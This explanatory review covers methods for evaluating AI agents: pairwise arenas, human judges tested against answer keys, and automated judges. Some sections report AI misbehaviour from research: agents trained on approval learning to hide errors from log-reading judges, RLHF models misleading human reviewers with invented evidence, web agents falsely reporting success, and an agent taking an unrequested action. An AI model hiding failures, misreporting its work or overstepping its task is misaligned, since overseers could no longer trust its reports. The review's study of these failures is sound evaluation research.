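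Evaluators at seven universities took part, all using the same kind of robot arm on a movable table. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies, the programs that control the arm. The server picks them at random and provides only their network addresses, so the evaluator does not know which policies they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs the policies one after the other, resetting the objects in between. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing.

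Atreya and colleagues collected 612 such comparisons of seven policies. To test the resulting ranking, they built a reference ranking, the "oracle", from a larger set of attempts. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran and scored the other five policies on the same task, for 4,284 attempts in all. The ranking from the pairwise votes matched the oracle much better than the ranking from an ordinary test with 44 attempts per policy across 17 fixed tasks.

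The experiment somewhat favored the comparisons over the fixed test. The oracle uses the same evaluators and tasks as the comparisons, and two in every seven of its attempts come from the comparisons themselves. The fixed test had its own tasks and a narrower range of settings, so it would have agreed less with the oracle even if both methods were equally sound. Still, the experiment shows that a test confined to a few settings can misrank policies that people intend to use everywhere.

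The pairwise ranking was already close to the oracle after 100 comparisons, or about five for each pair of policies. That seems very few, since separating two similar agents takes hundreds of votes. It was probably enough because some of the policies were much better than others, and even a rough order gives a high correlation.

Tasks of varying difficulty cause trouble for Bradley–Terry, which treats every comparison as equally informative. If the task is to fold a shirt and neither policy can pick it up, the evaluator's choice says little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues use a formula that allows for this:

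P(A preferred to B) = Σ_t ν_t × σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τ_t) × (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τ_t))

The sum runs over several hidden types of task. For each type t, ν_t is that type's share of the comparisons and τ_t is its difficulty. θ is a policy's general skill, ψ is how much better or worse the policy is on that type, and σ converts a score into a probability. Each term is the chance that A succeeds where B fails. The computer estimates all these numbers from the votes, without anyone sorting the tasks by type.

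If one policy has skill 1, another has skill 0, and neither has special strengths, then on a task of difficulty 0 the better policy succeeds while the other fails 37 percent of the time, and the reverse happens 13 percent of the time. On a task of difficulty 4, these figures fall to 5 and 2 percent. The odds in favour of the better policy are the same on both tasks, but on the hard one both policies nearly always fail. The formula doesn't account for cases where both fail, although the evaluators still had to choose a winner in them. It nevertheless produced a ranking closer to the oracle than Elo or plain Bradley–Terry did.

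Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently. Users of Computer Agent Arena showed no such preference for speed when both agents were correct. This may be because someone standing next to a robot has to wait while it hesitates, whereas a replay made of frames before and after each click leaves the hesitation out.

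Laboratories earn a credit for every comparison they run, and can use it for a comparison involving their own policy. This spreads the work, but researchers might recognise their own policy by how it behaves, even when its name is hidden. Atreya and colleagues had not tested what happens if evaluators cheat. They also concede that a network in which everybody chooses their own scene cannot show how one factor, such as the camera angle, affects performance. Measuring the effect of a single factor still takes a small controlled experiment.

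### What people's own tasks can show

Tasks that users bring are good for revealing failures a benchmark designer would not think of. Wang and colleagues found agents that lost track of their progress when converting a series of files, guessed at a missing file path instead of asking, and added text to a field they should have overwritten. Agents are also less likely to have been trained on these tasks than on those in a public benchmark.

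The tasks still represent only what people are willing to try on a public platform. Computer Agent Arena instructed paid participants in its consent form to leave out personal information, and it filtered out tasks that needed an account. This excludes most of what people do with e-mail, banking and company files. Arena began to close this gap in October 2026 by letting users connect Gmail and Google Drive to its agents. Some tasks may also be invented. Wang and colleagues asked paid participants for tasks they cared about, but a person who has to produce one on the spot may type the first thing that comes to mind.

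Success rates on such platforms are also hard to compare over time. As agents improve, people give them harder tasks, so the success rate could stay flat while the agents get much better. Arena's net improvement does not solve this, because it measures each model against the average of the others, and that average rises as stronger models join.

Users can judge only what they see when they vote, so someone may approve a financial spreadsheet and find a wrong formula days later. Platforms could ask a sample of users to judge the work again after a week and count how many change their minds.

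## Experiments that test human judges against a known answer

Researchers can find people's mistakes faster by showing them work whose true quality only the researchers know than by waiting for users to discover their own mistakes. The results also matter outside research, because many deployed agents depend on human judgment. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 86 deployed agent systems found that 74 percent rely mainly on human evaluation.

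### Short clips with a hidden score

The best-known early experiment trained agents, but its design also tests human judges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions, but hid the reward from the learning agent. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them. The agent trained on a reward model learned from these choices, and the researchers then measured how much true reward it earned.

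They also repeated the training with a perfect judge, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The difference between the two results shows how much human error reduced the agent's performance.

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the program. On the Atari games, which were harder, 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as 3,300 from the program. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing.

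Training on human judgments sometimes produced a better agent than training on the true reward. In Enduro, a racing game, the judges rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and their agent beat one trained on the real score. A judge who departs from the true reward may therefore be giving more useful feedback. These comparisons are rough, because each human result comes from a single training run, and for two robot tasks the judge was one of the researchers.

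Most judgments took three to five seconds. Longer clips gave the learner more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, judges spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip.

Christiano and colleagues also made the judges' task easier by limiting the answer key to what a judge could see in a video. They removed the original robot tasks' penalty for large torques, the twisting forces in the joints. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the 2018 follow-up, again used the game scores as the answer key.

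### Judges who see only part of what happened

In the same research, a robot hand hovered in front of an object and so appeared to be holding it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes adding thick white lines to the scene so that judges could estimate depth. This kind of fix works when the designer knows what the judges are missing.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where the designer doesn't know. In its model, a judge sees some evidence, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the two trajectories by their expected value under that belief. The probability that the judge prefers one trajectory follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with those expected values as the scores.

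One of their examples is an agent installing a software package while the judge sees only a log. The agent can skip the package, install it normally, or install it with error messages switched off. If the log doesn't mention the package, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. With illustrative values, and a judge who thinks the two explanations equally likely, the example looks like this:

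| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package installed | 6 | Success | 6 |
| Failed, error visible | −5 | Error | −5 |
| Failed, error hidden | −6 | Nothing | −3 |
| Not attempted | 0 | Nothing | −3 |

If installation works half the time, installing normally is worth 0.5 on average and hiding errors is worth 0. But the judge values installing normally at 0.5 on average and hiding errors at 1.5, so training on this judge's votes teaches the agent to hide errors.

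Evaluation goes wrong in the same way. This judge prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 88 percent of the time, whereas a fully informed judge would prefer the visible one 73 percent of the time. This judge would prefer the visible failure only if they believed that a failure had occurred in more than five out of six cases where the log shows none.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, and they call the opposite fault overjustification. It occurs when the judge is too suspicious. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a sceptical judge assumes that nothing happened, so the agent learns to produce a long log that the judge would rather not read.

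They prove that if training on such a judge produces an agent that is not truly the best, at least one of these faults must be present. The trained agent looks better to the judge than the best agent does but is really worse, so the judge must overrate the trained agent more, or underrate it less, than the best one. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence.

One remedy is to include the judge's beliefs in the training calculation. In four small tests with a simulated judge, this produced the best behaviour three times, while ordinary training failed every time, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck. The method requires knowing what each judge believes, and sometimes even that isn't enough. In the installation example, a success looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, so we can't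 learn from any number of votes how much the judge minds the agent doing so. Showing the judge the agent's commands would be simpler.

### Models trained on approval

Judges can also be wrong when they have all the information they need. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model better at seeming right than at being right. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that the robot and Atari experiments helped establish.

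One test used questions about long passages, where the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The other used programming problems. The researchers had an answer key for both. The passage judges were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question. The programming judges were 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per problem and could run the code. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

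The researchers ran two versions of the training on the passage model, one using approval from judges of similar question-and-answer arguments and the other using Arena's side-by-side votes on chatbots. Too few human judgments existed for programming, so there they trained on an automatic stand-in for the checks people usually make.

| Test and source of approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
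|---|---|---|
| Passages, similar arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Passages, chatbot votes | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

The judges tried at least as hard after the models were trained as before. On the passages they used the full three minutes both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 percent of judges made more errors after training, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. When models trained on the answer key were wrong, they misled judges far less often, which suggests that flaws in the approval signal were the cause.

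The judges' comments partly explain this. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and kept their arguments consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to write.

Some of these findings should carry over to agent trajectories. Judges had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so they had to rely on the model's account. BASALT judges also had little time, spending only a few minutes on long house-building videos. Many agents now write explanations and final reports, and hurried judges will rely on those too. The programming result applies almost directly to coding agents.

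A video is harder to fake than an argument, since a Minecraft agent can't make a house appear by describing one. The robot hand shows, though, that an agent can exploit the camera angle. The BASALT organisers also hired their judges after the agents were finished, so the agents could not learn those judges' habits. However, any model trained on similar people's approval may still have learned behaviour that wins these judges' approval.

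Wen and colleagues had judges evaluate one answer at a time, so their experiment doesn't show whether seeing two attempts together would protect judges from being misled. An honest attempt might expose a false claim in the other, or a confident wrong answer might beat a hesitant correct one. The version trained on chatbot votes, which compare two answers, still raised false approvals by 23.5 points, almost as much as the other version. This suggests that comparison may offer little protection, but the evidence is indirect and the models were small by current standards.

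### Reviewing long runs

Reviewers have far more material to check when an agent operates a computer than when it writes a passage of text. The recordings collected for *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) had a median length of 121 steps, and reviewers needed 212.5 hours to check 850 recording-instruction pairs, an average of 15 minutes each.

Reviewers can miss an agent's errors even while supervising it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that shows each step a web agent takes. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed. In another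 task, a log showed three items being added to a shopping cart when only two had been, and the participant believed the log.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent set up to sometimes produce correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that passed all the automatic checks. People readily caught the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem.

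Finding where a run went wrong is even harder. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students read failed runs and named the step that caused each failure. Two students reading the same run chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and 38.1 percent of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. If each run has one true cause, at least one student in every disagreeing pair was wrong, so their average accuracy can't have been higher than about 70 percent. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three trained annotators checked every step of shorter runs, averaging 27 steps, and reached only moderate agreement on which steps contained errors.

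Expert labels also contain mistakes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rechecked 30 web-agent runs that the annotators of an earlier dataset had marked as successes, and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but chose one with a phone screenshot. The recheck used a new definition of success, so some of the eight may be failures only under that definition.

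These experiments show that people miss errors in long runs. None of them varied the length of a run while keeping the task the same, so they don't show how quickly judges' accuracy falls as runs get longer.

### Summaries, highlighted steps and AI critiques

Most proposed aids are meant to save the reviewer from reading everything. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary on 12 people, who had to decide whether an agent's finished answer was correct. Each summary linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted.

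| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 390 s |
| Text with citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

The flowchart did worst because a sensible-looking sequence of steps reassured people even when one step had gone wrong. The list drew their attention back to what the task required. But each summary was tested on different tasks, so some of the gap could be due to differences in difficulty.

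The researchers then built the list into the full Magentic-UI display and compared it with the ordinary display, this time balancing the tasks. Accuracy was 77.1 percent with the new display (37 of 48 verdicts correct) and 72.9 percent with the ordinary one (35 of 48). The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one improved only their acceptance of right answers. With the new display, people caught errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were more confident when they missed one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

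The list's design may explain the false confidence. The researchers wrote the list to follow the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green tick. Such a list repeats the agent's false claims in a more convincing form.

Better displays help people find facts. In an eight-person study in *AgentGUI* (2026), a new interface raised the share of correct answers about an agent's run from 80 to 93 percent. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw the run as a workflow recalled 94 percent of the agent's major steps, significantly more than people who didn't. In one planted fault, the agent read the existing reviews but never used them to filter out old ones. The workflow showed the missing link between these two steps, while the final output gave little sign of it. However, the flowchart result suggests that understanding a run doesn't guarantee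 judging it well.

An AI critique gives reviewers a specific fault to check. Rosset and colleagues had two people judge each of 106 web-agent runs, then showed them an automated judge's verdict and scores. People changed 16.6 percent of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure, after the automated judge identified a problem they had missed.

Many of those changes are probably corrections, because people could check the alleged fault against the screenshots. But the study had no independent answer key, so it can't show which changes were corrections and which were deference to the software. The annotators agreed much more with the software, but agreement between them rose only from 79.6 to 82.5 percent. Mixing in false critiques would show how often people accept a critique without checking it.

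*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used an answer key, though for a different task. Its judges checked the accuracy of single sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with ten different kinds of AI help. The study tested this help on the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and people working alone were right 71.3 percent of the time.

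Showing people only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made people rely too much on the AI. As the judges improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse.

For trajectories, the equivalent would be software that finds the moments relevant to a question and leaves the verdict to the reviewer. *SearchAuditor* (2026) describes software that also suggests labels. The failed runs in the paper average 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, so a language model first marks suspect passages and proposes a label for each. Annotators can correct or reject any of the model's work. But only one annotator reviewed each run, so there was no second reading to catch what both the model and the annotator had missed.

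### More judges, better judges and direct questions

Adding judges helps when their mistakes are independent and each judge is right more often than not. In the fact-checking study, people were right 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote. When most judges fall for the same mistake, a majority vote makes the wrong verdict more likely. If each judge has a 65 percent chance of approving a wrong answer, as with the trained passage model, and judges err independently, a panel of five will approve it about 76 percent of the time.

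Using expert judges is the other obvious remedy, but there is little evidence that it helps. Experienced programmers were among those misled by the trained models, and Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable judges. *DigiData* (2025), which presents a dataset of phone tasks, trained over 100 reviewers, tested them against trusted answers, and counted a run as successful only if two reviewers agreed. These are sensible precautions, but the paper did not measure how much the training improved the verdicts.

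Direct questions have somewhat better support. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI marked each item on a checklist as pass or fail. Two students agreed on whether an agent had completed the whole task in 89 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the agent. Agreement on which step caused a failure was only 40 percent, though that is a harder question. A checklist can miss actions its writer didn't anticipate. In one *AgentHorizon* recording, the agent did the requested work but also published an update nobody had asked for, so a form should also ask whether the agent did anything unrequested.

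The answer key needs checking too, because a judge's correct verdict may be marked wrong. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), an automated judge scored 78.4 percent against OSWorld's test scripts. Its score rose to 92.8 percent after people examined the 35 disputed problems by hand, because the scripts accept only one predefined solution. Lù and colleagues had a similar problem with their own 850 recordings. People had made them all to satisfy particular instructions, but reviewers left out 327 because they could not resolve doubts about them.

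In nearly all the experiments on long runs, judges decide whether a single run succeeded, not which of two runs is better. The recordings in *AgentHorizon* would suit a test of side-by-side judgment. They come in pairs made for two similar instructions, so a researcher could show judges both recordings with one of the instructions, and only one recording would be right. In one case, the instruction was for a logo with a triangle, and the mismatched recording contained a pentagon. Judges might easily notice the difference when they see both logos, or they might just pick the better-looking one. At 15 minutes per recording, 100 comparisons would take about 50 hours.

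## How well automated judges match people

An automated judge gives a verdict on a trajectory without a person watching it. Most today are general-purpose models that receive the task, the screenshots and the list of actions. Researchers usually test a judge by counting how often its verdicts match human verdicts on the same trajectories. This treats the human verdicts as correct, even though people also miss errors in long runs.

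### Agreement, kappa and ranking

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same verdict. A useless judge can have a high agreement rate when most cases have the same verdict. In *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 116 attempts by a phone-operating agent, of which 27 succeeded. A judge that always answered "failure" would be right on 77 percent of them.

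Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach by luck, given how often each of them uses each verdict:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Yang and colleagues also ran an agent on a real phone and labelled 62 of its attempts by hand. The accuracy figures they give for their automated judge, CRATE, imply these counts:

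| | People: success | People: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE: success | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| CRATE: failure | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 24 | 38 | 62 |

CRATE and the people agree on 52 of the 62 attempts, or 83.9 percent. CRATE approves 30 attempts and people approve 24, so by chance both would approve 18.7 percent of the time and both would reject 31.6 percent of the time. Chance agreement is 50.4 percent, and kappa is (0.839 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.68. The judge that always answers "failure" has a kappa of 0.

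An automated judge can be wrong about many single cases and still identify the better of two agents, which is often all a developer wants to know. Suppose people prefer agent A to agent B in 64 percent of decisive comparisons, and the judge reverses a quarter of people's verdicts at random. The judge will prefer A in 57 percent of comparisons (0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 0.25). Showing that A is better then takes about four times as many votes as it would with human verdicts. Random errors like these only increase the number of votes needed, but errors that favour one agent can make the ranking wrong, and more votes won't correct it.

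Researchers compare two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. One version, Kendall's tau, takes the number of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs.

Judges can agree with people only so often, because people also disagree with each other. If two people are each right 90 percent of the time on pass-or-fail questions and make their mistakes independently, they agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Even a perfect judge would agree with either of them only 90 percent of the time. A judge that agrees with a person about as often as a second person does is doing as well as anyone can reasonably ask. It is hard to say whether 85 percent agreement is good without knowing how often two people agree.

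### Early attempts in game worlds

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, wanted to measure automatically how human an agent's movement looks. They recorded seven people and two kinds of agent crossing a large map in a commercial video game. Sixty participants each watched ten pairs of videos side by side and chose the one in each pair more likely to show a human player. When a pair included a real person, participants picked that person's video 84 percent of the time in one study and 77 percent in the other, and the majority was right on every such pair.

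Human votes were too scarce to train on, so Devlin and colleagues used labels that were already known and trained six classifiers to predict whether a person or an agent had produced each recording. The best two were correct 85 percent of the time, even though they saw only the player's coordinates. They agreed with the majority human vote equally often when comparing a person with an agent. The classifiers that saw the video probably did worse because they learned accidental details of the 100 human recordings used for training.

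Participants also compared the two agents with each other, and most found the agent with a coarse view of its surroundings more human-like than the one that received only numbers. All six classifiers did poorly on these pairs, and some ranked the videos in roughly the opposite order to the participants. Developers usually need this kind of comparison because they are choosing between versions of an agent. Devlin and colleagues also advised against using the classifiers as a training reward, because agents can learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

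DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), tested how well cheaper evaluations predict an expensive one. Its agents lived in the Playhouse, a set of simulated rooms in which a person asks the agent to do things such as fetching an object. The reference was live evaluation, in which people gave instructions and judged the results. This took about 2,200 five-minute sessions per agent. The team compared the resulting ranking of agents with three others:

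| Cheaper evaluation | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|
| How well the agent predicts recorded human actions | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks that code checks | 0.64 |
| People rating recordings of the agent in fixed scenarios | 0.81 |

For the last method, the team replayed a recorded human session up to an instruction, then let the agent take over. Annotators marked each recording as a success or a failure. This took less than a sixth of the human hours that live evaluation needed. The annotators were right about 90 percent of the time on recordings with known labels.

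Predicting human actions failed as a measure mainly because most recorded actions are unimportant. An agent can predict thousands of moments of standing still and miss the one moment when the person grasps the object. The scripted tasks had the familiar problem that success is hard to define, such as how high an agent must lift an object for it to count as lifted. The team concluded that both automatic measures were useful for spotting very bad agents but too noisy for comparing good ones. The reported significance levels imply that the three correlations are based on only about 20 agents, so the exact gaps between them are uncertain.

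The follow-up *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that agents trained on six scripted tasks, with rewards computed by the scripts, scored poorly on 162 more varied scenarios.

### Judges for web agents

A general-purpose model with written instructions can now act as a judge. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested one called WebJudge on six agents, each attempting 300 tasks on live websites. At least two people labelled every run, and a third settled disagreements. WebJudge first lists the task's requirements. It then rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5 and discards the irrelevant ones. Finally, it uses the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded.

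| Agent | Success rate, people | Success rate, WebJudge (GPT-4o) | Agreement | Success rate, WebJudge (o4-mini) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 81.8% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 79.1% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 86.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 81.4% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 86.3% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
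| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 86.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

Both versions of WebJudge disagree with people on roughly one run in seven, yet both rank Operator first, Claude 3.7 second and the other four agents far behind. The GPT-4o version has lower average agreement with people than the o4-mini version (83.6 percent against 85.7), but it puts 14 of the 15 pairs of agents in the same order as people do, compared with 13 for o4-mini. That one-pair difference means little, because the last four agents' success rates, as judged by people, are within three points of each other, and each rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points.

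The success rates that the judges assign to agents are less reliable than their rankings. The GPT-4o version overstates every agent's success rate by 3 to 11 points, and the o4-mini version understates it by 1 to 9. Both more than double Operator's lead over Claude 3.7. Reports of a success rate from an automated judge should name the judge, since changing only the model behind it changed Operator's rate by 13 points.

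Agreement with people also depends on what the judge sees. Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with earlier judges, using the same underlying models. A judge from the WebVoyager benchmark, which reads the agent's final message, agreed with people 74 to 79 percent of the time and often accepted false statements in those messages. Another judge, which looked only at the last screenshot, agreed about 79 percent of the time. On Operator's runs, agreement fell sharply for both judges as runs got longer, while agreement for WebJudge stayed fairly high up to 80 steps.

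Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had six experts label 1,302 runs by four web agents and tested 12 automated judges on them. For every judge, at least 30 percent of the runs it approved had failed. The best judge used GPT-4o and read a text version of the final page. On WebArena, one of the study's five benchmarks, counts worked out from the published rates show that this judge approved 45 of 191 failures and rejected 13 of 119 successes, so it agreed with the experts on about 81 percent of the 310 runs. Two experts agreed with each other on 89.3 percent of one agent's WebArena runs, about eight points above the judge's rate.

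The success rates on WebArena also show how uneven errors can change a ranking:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Programmatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overrates three agents by five to nine points and Qwen2.5-VL by 19, which puts it above GPT-4o. In one error that Lù and colleagues describe, the Qwen2.5-VL agent opened the wrong product page and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted the claim. Such errors might partly explain the gap, but a few examples can't establish that. These results show no sign that the GPT-4o judge favoured the agent built on GPT-4o.

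WebArena's programmatic checks also replace human judgment, and they understate every agent's success rate. Across all five benchmarks, such checks recognised only 56 percent of the successes. One check required the park's name alone, so it rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park.

Judges are worst at identifying unnecessary actions. Lù and colleagues also had experts mark whether an agent did something unnecessary that could have unintended side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported such an action, it was right only about 7 percent of the time, which means more than a dozen false alarms for each correct report.

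### Phones, Minecraft and professional work

Unlike WebJudge, CRATE, the phone judge, has a model look at the screenshot and action for every step and write down what is visible and what the action should do. A final model call checks each condition of the task against these notes and the last screenshot. When the open model Qwen2.5-VL was given all the raw screenshots at once instead of the notes, it approved 50 of the 62 hand-labelled attempts, including 26 of the 38 failures. Its agreement with the human labels fell from 84 to 58 percent, and its kappa from 0.68 to 0.26.

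CRATE agreed with people only slightly more often than a simpler judge that checks just the final state, matching them on 52 of the 62 attempts, compared with 51. The two make different mistakes, because judges that check only the final state reject many real successes when the last screenshot lacks evidence that the task is complete, as it often does. Yang and colleagues also ranked eight agents with CRATE and found nearly the same order as on the public AndroidWorld leaderboard. That is encouraging, though the leaderboard's scores come from programmatic checks, not from people.

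A safety version of CRATE looks for actions such as deleting data or leaking private information. On 204 runs, half of them unsafe, it was right 71 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.42.

For Minecraft, the MCU test suite has a vision-language model write criteria for each task and then score frames from the agent's video against them. Zheng and colleagues report 91.5 percent alignment with human ratings. Of these studies, this one is closest to the BASALT setting because its judge scores open-ended play. Agreement rates depend on how many cases were easy, so this result doesn't show that the judge could tell apart two agents that both build houses competently.

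GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, collects real tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a slide deck. For each task, experts from that occupation compare two finished pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them, and choose the better one or call them equally good. OpenAI also built an automated grader to predict these verdicts. It agreed with the experts about 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other about 71 percent of the time.

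The grader's 66 percent agreement with experts is only five points below the rate at which experts agree with each other, though well below MCU's 91.5 percent. The rate between experts is low because professionals differ about what good work is. OpenAI still described the grader as not yet reliable enough to replace the experts. The grader also sees only the finished files, so its results don't show how well an automated judge can assess the steps an agent took.

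### Approving failed attempts

Automated judges of web agents tend to err by approving flawed behaviour, which Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They tested for it on about 1,300 runs from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images. They used the benchmarks' scripts in place of people to decide which runs were correct. They first corrected clear errors in the VisualWebArena scripts, and the corrected versions matched human labels almost perfectly on a separate set of runs.

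The judges saw every screenshot and action. These are the results for five of the 14 models, before and after a remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose:

| Judge | Failures caught, before → after | Successes recognised, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% → 51% | 96% → 90% | 55% → 65% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% | 60% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% | 68% → 80% |
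| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% | 74% → 81% |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% | 81% → 86% |

Before the remedy, every judge was better at recognising success than at catching failure. If the bias is the same for all agents, it preserves their ranking but shrinks the gaps between their scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash approves 94 percent of successes and 45 percent of failures, so it would report a 65 percent success rate for an agent that succeeds 40 percent of the time, and 74 percent for one that succeeds 60 percent of the time. The 20-point gap shrinks to about 10, and a researcher would need about 3.6 times as many runs to confirm it, which adds expense even if the judge's verdicts cost little.

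Agents' claims about their own work explain some false approvals. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. But the judges in the study by Andrade and colleagues approved failures even though they did not see the agents' written reasoning. They often overlooked a missing step. In a typical case, an agent that had to buy the cheapest product of some kind simply took the first search result, and the judges wrote plausible explanations of why this was fine.

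Andrade and colleagues tried the usual ways of improving a model's answers on VisualWebArena:

| Method | Failures caught | Successes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 44% | 91% |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 47% | 90% |
| Majority vote over several answers | 48% | 92% |
| Extended thinking | 55% | 90% |
| Scoring criteria written for the benchmark | 53% | 83% |
| Two-step method | 71% | 84% |

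Taking a majority vote over several answers from one model barely helps, because a single answer about a failed run is wrong about half the time and the model tends to repeat its mistakes. How the question is asked matters more. A judge that could answer only "success" or "failure" caught 36 percent of failures, and adding a "partial success" option raised this to 47 percent.

In the two-step method, the model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then judges the full run using that description. This sets the standard before the model sees the attempt, which might otherwise bias it toward accepting what the agent did. A person who writes the form for a human judge also sets the standard in advance.

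But the two-step judge also rejects more of the runs that the scripts count as successes. Some of these rejections may be correct. If an agent bought the first search result without checking prices, and it happened to be the cheapest, the script counts a success, but the stricter judge rejects the run as an unverified guess. A customer might agree with either verdict. To see which kind of strictness is useful, Andrade and colleagues let the judges supervise an agent while it worked. The agent completed 45 percent of VisualWebArena tasks alone, 46 percent with the ordinary judge and 54 percent with the two-step judge. Better verdicts on failures improved the agent's work, which an agreement rate alone can't show.

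These models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much stronger. But agents have improved too, and Andrade and colleagues found that the bias was worse for weaker judges and for runs by stronger agents. Consistent with this, Xue and colleagues found that agreement was generally lower for Operator and Claude 3.7 than for weaker agents. An agreement rate measured on last year's agents may therefore not hold for this year's.

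A side-by-side question might avoid part of the problem, because a judge inclined to approve everything still has to say which of two failed runs is better. This would be worth testing on trajectories, since in these studies of web and phone agents, judges assessed only one run at a time.

### Comparing progress over time

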